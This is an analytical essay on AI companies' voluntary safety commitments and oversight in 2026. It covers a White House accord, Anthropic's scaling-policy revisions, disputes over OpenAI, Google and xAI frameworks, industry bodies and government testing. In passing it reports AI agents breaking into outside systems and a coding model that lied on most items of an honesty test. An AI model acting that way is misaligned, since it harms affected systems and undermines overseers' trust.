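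The next day, for example, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to fast-track a bill that would have required developers of advanced AI to install an emergency "kill switch". He needed unanimous consent, and his fellow Republican Rand Paul objected, as Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea as another delay.

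Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, wanted Congress to set safety standards by the end of the year. In an interview in The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*, he said that Americans' worries about AI had reached a tipping point. He did not endorse a bipartisan bill backed by Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz as a first step, because much of it dealt with reporting incidents after they happened.

On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. By 1 October, a Republican objection had blocked Senator Warner's AI safety bill, according to Belmore (2026) in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role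 as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

### What the accord contains

President Trump and the leaders of the six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September, a few hours after the report on the stalled talks. The text fits on one page, with signatures on a second. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, listed the four layers of controls and audits that companies should establish:

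1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
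4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

National Law Review pointed out that banks and public companies already work in a similar way, because managers should not be the only people who judge their own controls. But in those industries, the law supplies much of what the accord leaves out. The accord has no penalties, no federal agency to supervise it, no qualifications for auditors, and no requirement to publish their results. It also has no instructions for a board committee that receives an alarming report. The opinion blog AI Central counted 308 words in the accord and added that it contains no deadlines and names no auditors. In the earlier example, the public would struggle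 to tell a company that delivered 6 units from one that delivered 3.

Near its end, the accord states, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." This does not commit anyone to supporting a law. The people involved interpreted the accord differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Zuckerberg also called it "a start", according to *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (Common Dreams, 2026).

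Trump called the accord "morally binding", and National Law Review found no legal consequence for a company that ignored it. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, could arguably enforce it as a public promise. Federal law prohibits deceptive business practices, and the FTC has used that prohibition against companies that broke promises in their privacy policies. If a developer told customers that it followed the accord but had never hired an external auditor, the FTC could try to treat the statement as deceptive.

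The FTC could act more easily on a company's own specific claims than on the accord itself, because the accord describes what companies "should" do and a company could satisfy much of it with very weak measures. The FTC would also have to show that the promise was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them, and it would have to choose to bring a case. It was already investigating several developers over the summer's incidents, but nothing in the accord requires it to check whether the signatories keep their commitments.

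### Which motives fit the events?

The accord fits the pre-emption explanation fairly well. Its signatories included most of the leading American developers, which is close to the condition under which Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effect. The companies also offered little, as the model predicts when a law looks unlikely. By the time they signed, the Senate talks had stalled and Trump had promised never to "stifle" the technology, so they didn't have to offer much to avoid a federal law.

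It explains the earlier part of September less well. A company that only wanted to avoid a law would have little reason to ask for one, as OpenAI did. AI Central takes the contrast as a sign of bad faith and argues that the signatories accepted less than any of them had publicly demanded. That overstates their demands, since Huang and Zuckerberg had not joined the calls for a slowdown. The argument also leaves out Trump's role. Amodei could not have signed a binding law at a lunch hosted by a president who opposed one. He could choose only a weak accord or no accord, and he could have wanted more in either case.

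If the companies hoped to end the campaign for a law, they had not succeeded by the autumn. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", and campaigners kept asking for stronger protections. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Congress was still considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the accord's principles, including independent evaluation. A law modelled on the accord would go further than the companies had promised to accept, but it might still be weaker than what the public would have won without the accord.

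AI Central's main accusation is that the accord raises rivals' costs. If Congress turned the four layers into law, the signatories would already have written the rules, while smaller companies and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, would have to build the necessary teams from nothing. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has similarly called the developers' safety campaign a moat against competitors. Crowell & Moring gives some reason for concern by observing that the accord purports to represent both the companies that train advanced models and the much larger group of companies that deploy them.

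For now, however, the accord places no burden on firms outside it. The theory also doesn't easily explain why Nvidia signed, since Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and would probably lose business if regulation drove the smaller ones out of the market. Better evidence for the theory would be the incumbents opposing exemptions for small developers in a draft law, or insisting on expensive procedures that added little safety.

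Reputation is a simpler explanation, particularly for the companies that had played down the danger. The accord let them appear beside the president as responsible businesses, and it required few changes if, as AI Central claims, every signatory already had all four layers in some form. Altman said that OpenAI needed to make "very confident safety cases" so that people "don't have a bunch of anxiety", according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*. Anthropic also had investors to consider. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its prospectus warned of possible existential risks to humanity, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*. The warning may have been sincere, but it also offers some protection if investors later claim that the company hid the risks.

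Liability is a weaker explanation for the accord itself. A signatory could cite the accord's four layers in court as evidence of reasonable care, but a plaintiff could use the accord against a signatory that lacked one of them. A company that cared mainly about lawsuits might have avoided a promise as specific as having an external auditor.

The best evidence of sincere concern is a decision OpenAI made outside the accord. On 28 September it cancelled the release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because internal tests had shown that the model did not meet the company's safety standards. This probably cost OpenAI revenue, and no law had required it. But the company was under intense scrutiny, and another break-in by its agents might have cost it more. The next day, The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking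 outside systems, as Basu noted. Concern may have grown after the incidents, or ignoring the warnings may have become riskier for the company. The companies' endorsement of *Pacing the Frontier* is weaker evidence, since agreeing with a staff letter takes little effort and may help a company keep employees whom its competitors want to hire.

The wish to bind competitors fits Amodei's essay better than any other motive except sincere concern. A developer that fears its own technology has more reason to want others to slow down with it. But the accord did little to bind his competitors. Under it, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to the position that Huang and Zuckerberg had taken against him. A developer that broke the accord to get ahead would face no penalty, and the others might never find out.

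The companies can't easily fix this among themselves. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, and the regular meetings promised in the accord could attract more. A statute that set the same limits for everyone would largely remove that risk, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than a private agreement. A developer that wants to bind its competitors therefore has a strong reason to keep lobbying for enforceable rules after signing the accord, while one that signed to pre-empt a law has a reason to stop.

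## What happens to a safety commitment inside the company?

After a company publishes a safety commitment, it still has to decide what the commitment means in practice. The company's own staff usually judge whether a new model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy in unclear cases. Every three to six months, staff experts assess the risks of Anthropic's models in a Risk Report. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment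 is adequate and whether to go ahead with development or release.

Outsiders have a smaller role. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the Trust asks for one. Otherwise, it must get one only when the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether a model is that capable.

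Employees may be a stronger check than the annual review. At least 200 of them receive the full Risk Report and could notice if the public version were misleading. Employees can report breaches anonymously, including to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

Rost calls arrangements like this self-referential because the company designs the standards, runs the tests and decides how to act on the results. On accountability, he rated the voluntary commitments of leading AI developers as failing and the FDA as strong. In his view, publishing more wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody outside the company has the authority to act on that information.

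### Why organisations adopt rules they don't follow

In a 1977 article, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because society expects them, not because they help with the work. A hospital or school with the expected departments and procedures looks legitimate and more easily attracts money and support. But following every procedure closely could disrupt the work, so the organisation loosens the connection between its formal rules and its daily activity, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

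Schools were one of their main examples. A school carefully checks that its teachers have the right certificates, but it rarely inspects what they do in the classroom. Close inspection might reveal that the teaching doesn't match the official curriculum, so everyone assumes their colleagues are acting in good faith.

Decoupling can happen without anyone lying. The people who write an AI company's safety policy may believe in it, while the engineers who have to apply it may lack the time or training to do so.

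Research on AI companies has found some decoupling, but also some improvement. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI products. In finance, human resources and health care, some organisations made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. Studies published after 2023 more often found established testing procedures, and some companies had made good documentation part of employees' performance targets.

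Most of these studies relied on interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments, so the evidence is better at showing how employees describe their work than whether the products became safer. Much of the research also concerned fairness and transparency, so it may not apply to decisions about catastrophic risks, where a failed test could delay a company's most valuable product.

### How company procedures can become the legal standard

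The legal sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The law prohibited discrimination at work but did not make clear what employers had to do to comply. Employers created equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers recommended to one another. Over time, judges began to accept these structures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law. Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, meaning that the law gets part of its meaning from the organisations it is supposed to govern.

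Her evidence came from both employers and courts. In 1992 she reported, from a national survey of more than 300 organisations, that those more exposed to legal and public pressure tended to create equal opportunity structures sooner. In 2011 she and several colleagues published a study of more than 1,000 federal court opinions on employment discrimination, issued between 1965 and 1999. They found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' structures, often without examining whether they worked. Some of those judges may have been right to defer, since some grievance procedures do protect employees.

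AI law may be at an earlier stage of the same process. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but lets them decide much of the content. Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before the law took effect, rather than using its RSP to comply. She describes the new framework as much thinner and without binding safeguards. Anthropic says it wants to keep the RSP focused on its most important measures against catastrophic risk rather than expand it to cover every legal duty.

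If Edelman's theory applies, courts and regulators may come to treat a thin framework as normal because every developer has one. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for stricter rules, but her concern applies whatever Anthropic's motives are. Even a company with good intentions would have a reason to keep its more ambitious promises out of a document that could expose it to penalties.

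### The 2023 promises to the White House

Three years before the accord of 2026, the White House began collecting voluntary commitments from AI companies. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that the 16 signatories had kept them.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a passage from the original text. For example, the commitment on red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) became three indicators, which covered whether staff tested the system, whether outsiders tested it, and whether the tests included all the listed risks. A company scored 1 on an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the passage described, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations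 of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and Apple had the lowest, 13%, although Apple had signed only in July 2024 and had less time to publish evidence. The average scores for each commitment also varied widely:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
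| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Using AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Weight security was the weakest area on both of the study's averages, which differ because one scores the data company Palantir at 0% and the other at 100%. The high score for labelling is partly misleading because companies that made no audio or image models received full marks. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%.

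A score of 0 doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and describing security measures in detail can help thieves. A company may have protected its weights well and said nothing.

A score of 1 can also hide a problem. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. More generally, a company could publish all the right documents and make the same decisions it would have made without them. Scoring public documents can't detect this decoupling. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each commitment, for example after six months, and say what they changed because of it.

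### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic based the first RSP on conditional commitments. If a model became capable enough to help someone create a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level. Under the original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, the levels "implicitly" required Anthropic to pause training if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

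Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

- **The thresholds were unclear.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high, and by the time a longer laboratory study was complete, more powerful models were available.
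- **Governments had acted slowly.** Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act too.
- **The highest safeguards might be impossible for one company.** A report by the research organisation RAND described its strictest security standard as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community.

These reasons rested on a worry about competition. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

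Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave another reason. According to Gallagher, he said the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. This is a strong argument against letting a company interpret a rule that would be very expensive for it to trigger. It is also an argument for giving the judgment to someone outside the company, which would have relieved the pressure without removing the promise.

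Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such models, or soon will, can show that it has contained the catastrophic risks.

If Anthropic is in a close race and one competitor has weak safeguards, neither promise applies, although the policy says that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing anyway. This may be the most likely situation. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei has described leading American developers as often only a few months apart.

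How much the change matters depends partly on how firm the original promise was. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a catastrophe. Version 2 broadened this exception to cover competitors about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but conceded that people could easily have thought the commitment was binding.

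thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some concluded no developer's safety promises are worth anything. Williams and Freund were more favourable. They worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but thought it better for the company to say honestly what it would do than to make a promise it would not keep. They also noted that it hadn't lowered its existing safeguards.

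The new policy puts more weight on public reporting, and Anthropic has delivered some of what it promised. It published another *Risk Report* (2026) in August. In February it also set a goal of building an internal method that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met this goal in October, almost three months early. But Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether it had been met, and it describes such goals as public targets rather than hard commitments.

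Smaller revisions can matter too. In July 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for AI that automates AI research. The threshold now doesn't count as crossed if AI dramatically speeds up progress but other factors slow it enough to keep the overall rate constant. Anthropic explained that it meant the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it had found difficult to define. The explanation is reasonable, but the change shows how much a promise can depend on a definition that the company can rewrite.

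### OpenAI's interpretation of its rules

A company can also change the effect of a promise without editing it. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Altman called it the company's first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the OpenAI counterpart to the RSP. The Midas Project argued that this rating also required safeguards against misalignment, such as deception or sabotage of safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

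According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misinterpreted the framework. OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work on its own for long periods. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report released with the model. Gallagher reports that thezvi and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the wording and did not find it ambiguous.

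According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, but it chose the higher rating as a precaution and introduced monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities. The dispute was over a different set of safeguards. OpenAI's position would be more convincing if it had published the clarification before it had a model that the stricter reading would have affected. It also relied on a condition that was hard to check, since Gallagher notes that OpenAI said it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy.

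A similar dispute arose in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Calvin, the lawyer thezvi had quoted criticizing Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the model involved appeared to meet the framework's definition of "critical" cyber capability. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, agreed. OpenAI's rules required safeguards for that level before development could continue. In both disputes, critics could compare the text with the company's conduct, but no independent body could rule on the matter before the company went ahead.

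Google faced a similar question in February. Its framework requires a new evaluation when an update brings a material increase in performance. According to Gallagher, an updated Gemini Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which the earlier Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first said that its evaluations of the older model applied, then added that it had run further safety tests. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate safety documentation, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running the new model. If she is right, Google's mistake was to apply the old evaluation to a different model.

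### xAI's late framework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their most capable models. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. xAI, one of the signatories, published a draft that month, but Gallagher writes that it consisted largely of placeholders. xAI published a fuller version in August, six months after the deadline.

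In the August framework, xAI said it would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict what they appear to believe. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, whose rate was 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control may be greater with models that act on a user's behalf, as coding models often do.

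A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. This might mean that xAI made the model more honest to meet the limit, or that it stopped improving the model's honesty once the limit was met. Either way, a numerical limit was harder to keep than a vaguer promise would have been, and it made the gap between the promise and the release of Grok Code Fast 1 easy to see.

### Boards and trusts as overseers

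Internal bodies can see more than most outside critics, but their independence depends on who appoints them and what they can stop. The members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee sit on the company's board, so they oversee a company they also help to run. In 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. Kolter's testimony about his two requests is the best evidence that the committee has used this power, but outsiders can't tell from it whether the committee stopped a dangerous release or asked for a few more days of testing.

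Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is further removed from management. Under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, the trustees choose their own successors and can appoint a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. In 2025, for example, they appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

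The Trust has less direct control over models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report and then share their decision with the board and the Trust. But if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already create, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. This requirement applies to the argument that a company under competitive pressure would be most tempted to make. In April 2026 the Trust also gained the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

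There is no well-known case in which the Trust stopped a model. Under the current rules, its formal role in changing the RSP is only advisory. The trustees could oppose the removal of a promise like the pause pledge, but they could block it only through the directors they appoint, who also have to consider the company's finances.

### When commitments have held

Anthropic's third AI Safety Level is the clearest case of an advance commitment that changed a product. To meet its requirements, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that scan users' requests and a model's answers for dangerous content. It activated the safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, though it wasn't certain that its models had crossed the relevant threshold and could have used that uncertainty as an excuse to wait.

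However, Anthropic also says it could introduce these safeguards alone and at a reasonable cost. In the same month, it narrowed the security standard for this level to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could do so and that theft mattered less to the particular risks at this level. The commitment still led to real safeguards, but Anthropic adjusted its terms when it was time to meet them, and later dropped the pause pledge, which might have been much more expensive.

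OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that a company can keep to a standard even when doing so hurts it. OpenAI may have acted mainly under public pressure, but a commitment can bind a company that keeps it only to protect its reputation. It is harder to know whether OpenAI would apply the same standard in a year with less public pressure.

Anthropic slowed down at an earlier stage, before training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that the company would postpone its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The delay was at least six weeks, which Amodei considered substantial given how close competitors were to one another. Mathur reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and building restricted computing clusters to make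 its models harder to steal.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic had acted to meet a higher standard it had set for itself. The decision therefore shows that a developer can slow down under competition, but it is weaker evidence that an earlier promise forced it to do so. January will provide a better test of whether the standard constrains the schedule, because if the new safeguards aren't ready, Anthropic will have to choose between postponing training again and starting on time without them.

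## What do industry bodies and government partnerships do to oversight?

An AI developer that doesn't want to be the only judge of its safety promises can share the job with competitors through an industry body, or let a government institute test its models. Both arrangements bring in outsiders, but the companies usually keep the power to decide who those outsiders are and what they see.

### The Frontier Model Forum

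The members of the Frontier Model Forum are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, an applicant must show that it can develop or deploy the most capable models at scale. It must also publish its guidelines for managing their risks, give evidence of a review process that could delay or suspend a release, and help fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years. These are real entry conditions, but the page mentions no penalty for a member that stops meeting them and no procedure for expelling one.

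The companies also fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives make up its board, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. The Forum says it does not lobby. Most of the directors listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) worked on policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs. The Forum's revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, which is small compared with METR's recent fundraising.

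When the founders of the Frontier Model Forum announced it in 2023, they promised outsiders a role through an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", according to the Forum's *Our purpose*. In 2024 the Forum still said on its website that a global advisory board would inform its work. Its current description of its governance mentions only the board of member representatives. If the advisory board never met, the Forum didn't practise even formal co-optation, because it gave its critics no place on a board.

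The Frontier Model Forum mainly produces guidance, including papers on how to test models for biological risks, where to set danger thresholds and how to use outside assessors. In late 2026 it released a method for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. Assessors score a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. A common scale could help companies fix the worst problems first. The Forum invited outside comments on the method until 21 December.

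Guidance can also influence what outsiders expect to see. In March 2025 the Forum proposed sorting the results of biological safety tests into those made public, those shared only with trusted experts and those kept inside the company. There are good reasons to keep dangerous biological details private, but the proposal reflected the thinking of the member companies, which may also want to keep embarrassing results private.

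The same month, the members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats against them and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. This may be the Forum's most useful work, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's. Outsiders can't easily check whether the agreement helped during the break-ins of 2026, because the companies send the warnings to each other.

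The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme funded by its four founders and several philanthropic donors. In November 2025 the fund awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients. An earlier grant helped SecureBio build a test of whether models can solve practical problems in virology laboratories. Regulators and academics can now use the test as well, which benefits the public, but the grant also means that an evaluator of AI models has received money from a fund partly financed by AI developers.

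### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI has given critics a larger role. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, and Apple joined soon afterwards. They gave about half the seats on its first board to people from outside the founding companies, including Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union and Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI, then a nonprofit. By 2020 the Partnership had more than 100 members, over half of them nonprofits.

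Access Now, a digital rights organisation, joined the Partnership on AI hoping to influence companies. When it joined, it said that ethical principles could only be a first step and needed binding safeguards to back them up. It resigned about a year later, on 13 October 2020. Access Now wrote in its resignation letter that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. It had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically.

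The letter also described a disagreement over whether to ban facial recognition and other technologies that enable mass surveillance. Access Now wanted an outright ban, but the Partnership's members held "radically differing views" and could not agree on one. A better-run forum might not have resolved this, so recommendations may have been weak partly because the Partnership sought consensus among more than 100 organisations.

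In Gamson's terms, Access Now was co-opted, because it gained acceptance without new advantages. But it avoided the last stage of co-optation, in which a critic would lose too much by leaving. Its work didn't depend on the Partnership, so it lost little by resigning. It also had a reason to put its effort elsewhere, because protests had apparently changed the conduct of three founding members more in a few weeks than the Partnership had in years. In June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had each restricted their sales of facial recognition after protests over the police killing of George Floyd.

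One organisation's resignation is limited evidence, since many other nonprofits stayed. The Partnership has also become more specific about what it asks of companies. In 2023 it published guidance on releasing large models and a framework for synthetic media, such as AI-generated video. OpenAI and TikTok were among the early supporters of the framework, and several supporters later published case studies of how they had applied it. But a company that writes its own case study can choose a flattering one, and the Partnership cannot inspect or fine its members.

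### Testing by government institutes

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests AI models for the US government. In 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it early access to their models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, and the older ones were renegotiated to match the Trump administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often remove or reduce a model's safeguards for these tests so that government experts can see what it can do.

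No law requires the developer to grant this access. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the 2024 agreements also did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The centre has published some results, including a joint report with its British counterpart on OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024. It can write more freely about companies that have not given it access. In September 2025 it published a detailed and critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which anyone could download and test.

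If a model does badly, the centre can't stop its release. NIST describes the benefit of the agreements as "voluntary product improvements", and there is some evidence of these. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the centre had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. Together the flaws could have let an attacker take control of systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. This is the company's own account, but it describes specific flaws and a specific fix, so it is better evidence of useful cooperation than a signed agreement.

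A flaw that takes a day to fix is an easy case, because the company and the public both want it fixed. A harder test of the agreements would be if the centre found a danger that OpenAI could remove only by delaying a release for months.

Britain's AI Security Institute works on similar terms and also publishes some of its findings. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reported that Microsoft signed an agreement with the institute in May 2026, around the same time as its American agreement. The institute has a public budget and many technical staff, so it depends on developers mainly for access.

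The American centre is also vulnerable to political pressure. Congress has never given it a permanent legal basis, so an administration can change its purpose or its leaders. In 2026 the administration pushed out a new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Burns had given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. Officials could reasonably worry about a director testing his former employer's models, but the administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. Staff who fear their own government may be no freer to publish than staff who fear losing access to companies' models.

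### The June 2026 order

The 30-day review that President Trump ordered in June 2026 is separate from the centre's agreements and covers models with advanced hacking skills. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out how it should work:

1. Government agencies develop a classified set of tests for a model's cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
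3. A developer that has volunteered gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Under the order, nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance. A developer can therefore refuse to participate, or participate and still release its model after an alarming result.

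The companies may have helped to shorten the review. A draft from May gave the government 90 days, and some industry officials wanted only 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The final version allowed 30 days, closer to what those officials wanted. This alone doesn't show capture, since a long review also delays people who would use a model to fix their software. But the Congressional Research Service warns that 30 days may be too short to find the risks.

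Forlini (2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the contents of the unpublished framework, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed some details. The framework does not clearly define a state-of-the-art model or a national security risk, and it excludes open models. It requires secure storage and detailed logs of who uses a model during the review. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the text was still unpublished on 10 September.

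It is unclear how much the developers influenced the text. Politico reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had edited a draft in late July, but Semafor's sources said those companies had not seen the details before a briefing on 4 August. Both reports could be true if the companies commented on an early draft and the White House then changed it. The administration could settle the question by publishing the drafts.

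Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides whether a model crosses it, with no outside validation. The classified tests may need to stay secret, because publishing them could help hackers or let developers train models to pass them. Those reasons don't apply to the rules about who takes part and what happens after a bad result.

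The order may become stronger in practice than on paper. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned companies that the order's review periods could become a general expectation. The government also has powers outside the order. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Such a suspension is a serious consequence, but if officials decide case by case, without published criteria, a developer can't know which safety measures would protect it and may conclude that good relations with the White House matter more.

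### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried to regulate itself after a toxic gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. In the late 1980s the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to accept principles and codes on subjects such as preventing pollution, transporting chemicals safely and planning for emergencies. They assessed their own progress and reported it to the association. The association could in theory expel a company that ignored the codes, but it had not expelled one.

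Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) by comparing its members with chemical companies that didn't belong to it. They used data for 1987 to 1996 from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database in which American factories must report their releases of listed chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory's releases with those expected from a factory of its size in the same line of business.

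The whole industry became cleaner after Responsible Care began, so the association could point to falling pollution among its members. King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme had sped up this improvement, and found that members improved more slowly than non-members.

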